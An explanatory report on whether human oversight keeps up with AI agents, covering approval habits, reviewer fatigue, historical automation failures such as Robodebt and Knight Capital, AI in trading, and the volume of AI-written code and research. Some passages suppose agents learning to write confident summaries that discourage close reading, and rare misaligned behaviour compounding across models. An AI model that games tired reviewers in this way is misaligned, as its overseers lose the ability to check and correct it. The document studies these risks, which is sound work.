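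Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests without close review. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so it can't show how many harmful actions they let through.

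### What users still watch for

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by watching it work and interrupting when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were monitoring the agent and had changed their method of oversight.

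*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, most of them with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. In another 45.7 per cent they objected afterwards, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something did not work. People who object this often are still paying attention to what the agent does. However, an AI model classified the objections. The developers were also early adopters, so other users may object less.

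People seem to check mostly whether the agent is doing what they asked. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users notice a wrong result because it gets in their way, but they may have no reason to interrupt an agent that finishes the job and also copies a password to the wrong place. High interruption rates are therefore good evidence that people steer their agents, but only weak evidence that they would catch a harmful side effect.

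### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system does more by itself, its operator practises less, follows the work less closely, and becomes less able to take over when the system fails. Yet the cases that still need a person tend to be rare and difficult, and they demand the most skill. An insurance reviewer who has not settled a claim by hand for two years may be the only person available when a claim is too hard for the agents.

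Their argument combines a short-term effect with a long-term one. Over hours, people watching a system that rarely fails become less vigilant and rely on quick signs of quality, such as fluent writing or a passed test. Over months or years, people who no longer do the underlying work lose the knowledge they need to judge it, and newcomers may never gain that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage close reading, which would make later approvals even less informative.

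Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. In their view, better explanations and logs would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, can increase unjustified trust, and still need an alert reader.

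Some evidence supports the short-term effect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in one, although the comparison is between different people. In the flight simulator study, students with an aid monitored worse than students without one, but that comparison covers the whole session, so it does not show whether their monitoring declined over time. Several of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less after a run of good results.

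The long-term effect is more of a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed earlier research rather than running an experiment, and some of it concerns other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Dissanayake and colleagues' results support one step of the argument. Better programmers fixed more defects, so a loss of skill would presumably lower the catch rate. But participants with more experience of AI agents fixed about as many defects as the rest, and they would be expected to fix fewer if using agents had already weakened their judgement. With 36 people and a single session, the study could easily have missed such an effect. A proper test would give the same reviewers planted errors over many months and compare them with colleagues who still did some of the work by hand.

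### When reviewers stay alert

Reviewers become more careful after they see a failure. One interviewee said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their results. More of their checks tested the actual requirements, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

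These results are evidence against the idea that oversight inevitably decays, but they don't remove Bainbridge's problem. Failures keep people alert only while people keep seeing them. If agents improve until visible failures are rare, users will get fewer reminders to check, and most of the remaining errors may be silent.

Personal stakes have a less consistent effect. One participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have deserved more checking. In a simulator experiment with airline pilots, making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven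 types of action without close review more often than other developers. People may be less motivated to check by possible harm to others than by the possibility of having to redo their own work.

The design of a request probably matters too. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out a single action. Part of the difference must come from people rejecting plans because they would prefer another one, but readers can also see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands. This correlation may exist only because careful people are more inclined to read diffs.

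Mitchell and colleagues recommend going further and making reviewers do some of the thinking before they can approve. A reviewer might have to record a judgement before seeing the agent's answer, or say what assumption the approval rests on. They also suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and submit it for review as a whole, which would replace many small requests with fewer, more informative ones. They acknowledge early evidence that people may like a system less when it is designed to discourage overreliance. If a company makes these steps optional, its busiest reviewers may be the first to turn them off.

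## What happened when earlier automated systems ran ahead of their overseers?

Ordinary software was applying bad rules at high speed long before AI agents existed. Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan made false accusations for years. In US financial markets, a crash in 2010 and a broker's software fault in 2012 each lasted less than an hour. Official inquiries examined all four cases, so their causes are unusually well documented.

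### Two agencies that averaged people's income

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The software divided the annual income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The software spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at $1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that she had $13,000 in unreported income and owes money. This method works only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits rarely have.

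The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. After the Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019, the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and reduced to zero every debt that was based on averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

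Michigan's MiDAS system, which searched unemployment claims for fraud, made a similar mistake. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged them over the whole quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits for seven therefore appeared to have concealed earnings. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 fraud findings in which its staff had played some part. Averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the findings it reversed, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

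The agency's final count, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that went to an investigator.

Press reports often give higher error rates. The 93 per cent in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an early review of only some cases. The 92 per cent in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) is based on appeals, and people with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal. All these rates are shares of fraud findings, so they don't cover claims that MiDAS did not flag as fraud.

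Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to deceive anyone. The distinction mattered because Michigan could charge a fraud penalty of four times the disputed amount and take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but refunds could not make up for the time people had spent without the money.

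### Did volume defeat review?

In Michigan, people could probably have checked the computer's work. MiDAS and the investigators produced about 2,700 of these fraud findings a month. In the first four months of 2017, staff re-examined about 3,600 a month. They were under political pressure by then and may have had extra help, so their normal capacity was probably lower. But a small sample would have revealed the problem. A proper review of 20 of the computer's decisions, chosen at random, would on average have found about 17 wrong.

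Even with a person involved, many wrong findings got through. Investigators approved almost 10,000 that the agency later reversed. Automation bias may explain some of these, but averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who applied the same rule as the computer would reach the same wrong answer, however long they spent on the file. The lower reversal rate in these cases doesn't prove that investigators caught many errors, because the agency may have referred different kinds of cases to them.

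Appeals should have been a second check. Claimants' lawyers noticed a surge in them, and according to Open Minds, the state auditor found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. But only about 7 per cent of the period's fraud findings were resolved on appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, so they could not appeal in time. As a result, the agency missed complaints that would have shown it what was wrong.

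Australian officials had clearer warnings. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that the proposal put to cabinet said no change in the law was needed. The Royal Commission recorded that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it for almost three more years. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases. The department kept averaging and did not appeal, although an appeal could have produced a public ruling.

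Robodebt removed human review to increase volume. Officials had previously asked employers for payslips in many such cases, but the new scheme left recipients to prove what they had earned years before. The volume explains why no official looked closely at most of the debts, but not why the scheme survived. The flaw was in the rule, so properly examining one case was enough to cast doubt on all the others. Slower software would have harmed fewer people, but ministers and senior officials would still have had to act on the warnings to stop the scheme.

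### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. It closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the May 6 flash crash to an investment firm that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the firm's program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which did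 take account of price and time, took more than five hours.

The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. Each minute, the program would sell 9% of the number of contracts others had traded in the minute before, or 900 contracts if they had traded 10,000. But much of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency firms, whose computers buy and resell within seconds. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were passing the same contracts back and forth, and the selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

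Other programs spread the fall from futures to shares by buying the cheaper futures and selling the shares. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few moments earlier, but they did not cancel the trades of investors who had sold at a 50 per cent loss.

Regulators took almost five months to diagnose the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September. The diagnosis was still incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the following year. How much any one trader contributed is still disputed.

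### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the origin of a fault in Knight's software, which divided each customer's order into smaller orders and sent those to the market. An old function in this software, unused since 2003, used a counter to detect when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter and did not retest the old function.

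In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for the old function. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch activated the old function on that server. The function no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers had all the shares they wanted.

Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for every minute the fault ran.

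From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error in the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old function started running there too.

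According to the SEC's order, the account where Knight's unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The final position was about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales together. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in about one second. No person could have reacted in that time, but software could have enforced the limit that had already been set.

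| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Flash Crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rule | Treat annual income as if earned evenly | Treat quarterly wages as if earned evenly; treat honest mistakes as fraud | Sell 9% of the last minute's volume at any price | Keep trading after the customer's order is complete |
| Decisions | Debts against more than 400,000 people | 62,784 fraud findings, excluding appeals | 75,000 contracts sold | 4 million trades |
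| Error rate | All debts based on averaging were unlawful | 85% by computer alone; 44% with an investigator | No meaningful rate; more than 20,000 trades cancelled | All 212 orders that the old function handled |
| Detection lag | At most 18 months; the stop came almost three years later | Up to 22 months | Nobody understood the cause before the fall ended | About 45 minutes |
| Who noticed first | Government lawyers, before the launch | Claimants and their lawyers | The futures exchange's software | Staff watching positions at the open |
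| Undone | Debts cancelled, money refunded | Findings reversed, money refunded | The most extreme trades; most of the fall in prices | Trades in six stocks |
| Not undone | Deaths and distress | Hardship while the money was gone | Losses on trades that stood | The $460 million loss |

### Why the fast faults spread

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the standard account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system is *tightly coupled* if each step quickly triggers the next and there is little slack to absorb a mistake. It is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Perrow argued that when a system is both, small faults will sometimes combine and spread before its operators understand them. He called the result a normal accident because he thought it was built into the system, even if it was rare.

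Knight fits much of this description. Leaving old code in place, moving a counter, reusing a switch and missing one server did no visible harm separately, but together they left the system unable to stop buying and selling. Each bad order reached the market before anyone could question it. The staff's attempted repair resembles the operators' response at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, one of Perrow's main examples. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water.

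His claim that such accidents are inevitable fits Knight less well. A second technician might have found the missed server, and a working limit would have stopped the orders. The Flash Crash is the better example, because many firms' programs mostly did what their owners intended, and no single firm could see how the programs would interact.

The benefit systems were not tightly coupled, since weeks passed between a debt notice and a payment, and an official could have suspended the notices on any working day. Both market cases support the idea that automated decisions can do serious harm before people understand them, although warnings went unread at Knight for an hour and a half. Robodebt instead shows the harm that can result when institutions do not want to hear that they are wrong.

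### How to stop a market

People cannot diagnose a fault in seconds, so exchanges use *circuit breakers*, rules set in advance that halt trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15 minutes, unless the market is about to close, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. In 2010 the rule required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, so the Flash Crash, which stopped just short of that, did not trigger it.

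After the crash, regulators added price limits for individual shares. Exchanges now reject trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. The limit is usually 5 per cent for large companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

Neither rule is well suited to a fault like Knight's, which hardly moved the market as a whole. Such a fault calls for a *kill switch*, which cancels one firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. The firm, its broker or the exchange can operate it, and software can trigger it when losses or positions pass a limit. However, a firm that loses access to the market may be stuck with shares it was about to sell.

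The best evidence that a pause can work comes from the Flash Crash. At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the E-mini's exchange in Chicago paused trading in the contract for five seconds because the waiting orders would have pushed the price down too far. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to rise. The pause was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, but it interrupted the cycle of selling.

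Other pauses on the same day probably made things worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved sharply, so that staff could investigate. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped at once, shares lost most of their buyers. Unlike the exchange's pause, which stopped buyers and sellers together, the firms' pauses removed buyers while the market stayed open.

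### March 2020 and the magnet effect

The market-wide breakers had their first real test in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered the 7 per cent halt on four days. On three of them the S&P 500 closed below the level that had triggered the halt, down 7.6 per cent on 9 March, 9.5 per cent on 12 March and 12.0 per cent on 16 March. On 18 March it recovered slightly to close down 5.2 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

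That is weaker evidence than the five-second pause. The group's members had helped design or run the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without halts. The Federal Reserve also took emergency action that month, so it is hard to say what calmed investors. Prices were responding to real news, which a 15-minute halt could not change.

Critics argue that halts can hasten selling. An investor who expects trading to stop may sell early, while it is still possible, and if enough people do this they push the price to the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues show in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can lower prices and make them more volatile as they near the threshold.

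In January 2016 China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On the breaker's fourth day in use, the market hit the first limit soon after opening and the second within minutes of resuming. Regulators then suspended the rule. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had good reason to sell quickly, so the episode may be better evidence about that design than about halts in general.

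Limits on individual shares can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 US shares and funds. Traders then struggled to price funds whose underlying shares were not trading, which kept some buyers away.

Halts seem most useful when programs are reacting to each other and prices no longer reflect any news, and less useful when investors have good reasons to sell. A halt cannot repair the fault, so the damage can continue if nobody finds the cause before trading resumes.

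### AI agents and correlated trading

AI agents could recreate the problems of the Flash Crash if many firms used agents built on the same few models and those agents all decided to sell at once. The Bank of England pointed out in its 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* paper on AI that firms' collective behaviour can endanger the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, also published guidance in 2025 on how supervisors should track AI adoption, as A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors* describes.

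The warnings grew more specific in 2026. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* predicted that risks from AI would probably increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, the Bank planned to test for herding, in which traders copy one another or react in the same way, because it could amplify selling in a crisis. In June, a Financial Stability Board (FSB) consultation report warned that shared models and data could have this effect in a downturn (reported by The Asian Banker). In August, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that markets were still vulnerable to a disorderly fall and warned about the risks of frontier AI (*FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central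 Bank Governors*).

These forecasts concern a kind of trading that is still uncommon. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026). The FSB's consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), similarly found banks more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for internal processes. Fast trading programs are already common, but most are not autonomous AI agents.

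Whether AI agents would herd is also uncertain. The high correlations between models' forecasts described earlier suggest that they might. But in laboratory experiments, language models acting as investors relied mostly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people did, although instructions to maximise profit could still induce them to herd. In other simulations, simpler learning programs were more prone than language models to damaging runs on a fund. BIS, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, has started building a better test, *Project Logos* (2026), which puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market.

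The FSB's final guidance, published in October 2026, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the board also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", since agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An approval trigger makes sense for a large loan, which can wait an hour, but is much less useful for an agent trading in a falling market, where the price may change before anyone reads the request.

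Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to keep a person in the loop for everything agents do. She raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. The Flash Crash suggests that the switch's design would matter a great deal, because a switch that stopped only the AI agents would also remove any that were buying. If those agents had become a large part of the market, the remaining traders might be unable to absorb the selling.

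## Is AI-written software and research already outrunning review?

People wrote the software that failed at Knight Capital, but AI systems now write most of the new code at the leading AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that put the share at 75 per cent or more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detail. In May 2026 the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

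Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The increase is a better guide to reviewers' workload, since reviewers who read everything now have eight times as many lines to read for each colleague.

Outside these companies, the share is harder to measure. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17 per cent of the changes to open-source AI projects by mid-2026. This is a minimum, since much AI use leaves no trace. GitHub, the site where most of the world's software is developed, recorded about a billion saved changes in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week.

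### What has happened to code review

In traditional code review, a second programmer reads each proposed change before it is merged and comments on particular lines. Anthropic says this has become "a new bottleneck", and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes first. Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers whose remarks suggest that people there now read less of the code. Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and another recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These individual remarks don't show how common it is to leave code unread.

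Bodkin and colleagues also measured review in public projects run by 224 organisations, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. In both periods, someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no detected AI use. The share was typically eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

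The number of comments per line fell much more. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on other changes. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor's output had almost tripled, so the total number of comments hardly changed. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to spread over more code.

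The multiplication is rough because it combines a median with an average over all changes. Fewer comments also don't always mean less careful reading, since automated reviewers may now make the routine comments and AI-written code may contain more lines that need none. But if reviewers did read less carefully, the catch rate could have dropped while the share of changes under review looked adequate.

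For the 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 per cent by 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the 2026 figure was about 40 per cent.

### Do more errors get through?

Researchers have measured more code and fewer comments per line, but not a resulting rise in defects or outages. Chan and colleagues noted in 2026 that there was little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

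Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, though not all agree. At equal quality, eight times as much code contains eight times as many bugs. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. By a rough calculation, if the reviewer removed a third of the extra bugs and nothing else changed, more than five times as many bugs as before would still reach users.

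The true increase could be much smaller. Some of the new code is for exploratory tools, where a bug does little harm, and some of it removes old bugs. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic's staff also correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year ago. The company treats this as evidence that the code works, but engineers would also step in less often if they were paying less attention. Anthropic's success rates for Claude's coding sessions don't show which explanation is right, because another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and copies of one model tend to share blind spots.

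Human review may not have been very thorough before AI either. *Codex Subagents & Claude 1M Context Fix Agent Workflows*, a second-hand summary, reports that the share of Anthropic's code changes receiving a substantive review rose from 16 to 54 per cent after the company introduced an AI review tool, which takes about 20 minutes per review.

### Can good practice replace reading?

Many software teams would reply that they never relied on reading every line of code. They run automated tests, release a change to a small share of users, watch for problems, and restore the old version if something goes wrong.

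Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and a faulty change makes one in a thousand fail. The change causes 2,500 failures in six hours if it is released to everyone, but only 25 if it is released to 1 per cent of users. Those 25 may be enough to trigger an alarm and an automatic return to the old version, without anyone having to read the faulty line.

Chan and colleagues offer a related analogy to compilers, the programs that turn code written in high-level languages into machine instructions. Hardly anyone reads those instructions, yet compilers let people build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. The analogy is encouraging but incomplete, because a compiler translates exact text by exact rules, while a coding agent has to interpret a request in ordinary language that leaves much unsaid.

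After Claude's 800 fixes, an engineer could see that errors had fallen a thousandfold without reading every fix, but the error count would not show whether a fix had exposed customers' passwords. Tests can also miss a mistake if the agent that misunderstood the request wrote them. Going back to the old version can make things worse if the diagnosis is wrong, as it did at Knight.

Staged release therefore works well against errors that the old version would not cause and that soon show up in something the company measures. Most website bugs are probably of this kind, which is a good reason not to treat every unread line of code as a danger. Staged release covers much less of the work AI companies now give their agents.

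### How much research agents do unaided

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so choosing more suitable tasks may explain part of the improvement.

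Success rates on individual kinds of task differ widely from the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A researcher who delegates a task still has to find out whether the agent succeeded. Sometimes that will be obvious, but a plausible but flawed analysis may take as long to check as to redo.

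In October, OpenAI's agents worked an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour days. Someone who spent a full working day only on checking would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. Running time is an imperfect measure of the reviewing load, since an agent that monitors a training run for hours may produce one line to read. But it has risen steeply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that agents' total working time was below that of the human staff before June and 3.1 times as much by mid-August.

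More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said that people also still set research priorities and decided whether to expand, pause or release a system.

The overall effect on progress is less certain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But it had no controlled experiment, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

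The companies' forecasts go well beyond these measurements.

| | Measured | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Claude's code will be better than human code within a year (Anthropic) |
| Research | Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI) |
| Review | Comments per line fell by more than half in open-source AI projects | Human review will limit the pace of AI development if it can't match Claude's (Anthropic) |

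Other sciences show milder signs of the same strain. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research, and reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that academic scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. The scientists may have checked other answers outside the chat.

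### The 722 manuscripts

Reviewers have the best chance of keeping up in mathematics, because a computer can do much of the checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts that day and made further corrections later in the month.

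Three in 722 counts only the papers withdrawn within a day for errors someone considered serious, so it is not an error rate. Conditions for finding errors were also unusually good, because the manuscripts were public and attracted wide attention. Withdrawing a paper also undoes most of the harm if nobody has relied on it yet.

The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check. An author (human or AI) writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If a sign is wrong, the next step usually doesn't follow, and the checker rejects the proof.

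With a proof checker, review takes little work because a reader no longer has to follow the argument. They only have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, which may fill a page when the proof fills a hundred. A proof checker also avoids the main weakness of using one AI model to review another, because it applies logical rules and shares no training with the model that wrote the proof.

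A person must still check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the formal version would have a one-line proof, since any even number is 1 plus the odd number just below it. The proof checker would correctly accept that proof, but the actual conjecture would remain unproved.

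The other 55 per cent of the manuscripts, about 400, need human readers. A specialist who spent a week on each would take about eight years to read them all. OpenAI's model wrote them in far less time, so even mathematics has a review backlog where formal proofs are missing.

### Why most decisions have no proof checker

A proof checker works because mathematicians can state in advance exactly what counts as a correct answer, and because the answer does not depend on facts about the world. Whether an insurance claim is honest does depend on such facts, so an insurer cannot define an honest claim in a proof language such as Lean. A checker could confirm that the agents had applied the company's rules, but not that the hospital letter was genuine.

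Programmers can prove that a sorting routine always returns a sorted list. To prove that a program bills customers correctly, they would first have to write down everything a correct bill requires. In the experiment where an agent's billing code ignored refunds, a formal proof would have revealed the defect only if the specification mentioned refunds, and anyone who remembered to mention them would probably have tested for them too.

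Experiments are even harder to review. Software can rerun the analysis and confirm the numbers, but someone still has to judge whether the result supports the conclusion. That depends on whether the data were suitable, whether the measurement captured what the researcher cared about, and whether something else could explain the outcome.

### When AI builds AI

AI companies now delegate to AI some decisions that shape the next model, such as which data to train it on, how to score its answers and which experimental results to trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of this work AI does. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February, although the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad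 request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the result, and they propose that outside auditors question staff about it.

An unreviewed mistake matters more in software that trains or evaluates AI models than in most other software. A faulty payment program makes wrong payments until someone repairs it. A fault in training can end up inside a model that millions of people use, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that it may be undetectable there and that removing it means retraining the model. A fault in evaluation software could let a dangerous model pass the test meant to stop it. The new model may then write code and run experiments for its successor, so an unnoticed error can affect the work that might have exposed it. Anthropic describes a future in which rare misaligned behaviour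 compounds in this way from one model to the next, though it has not observed this happening.

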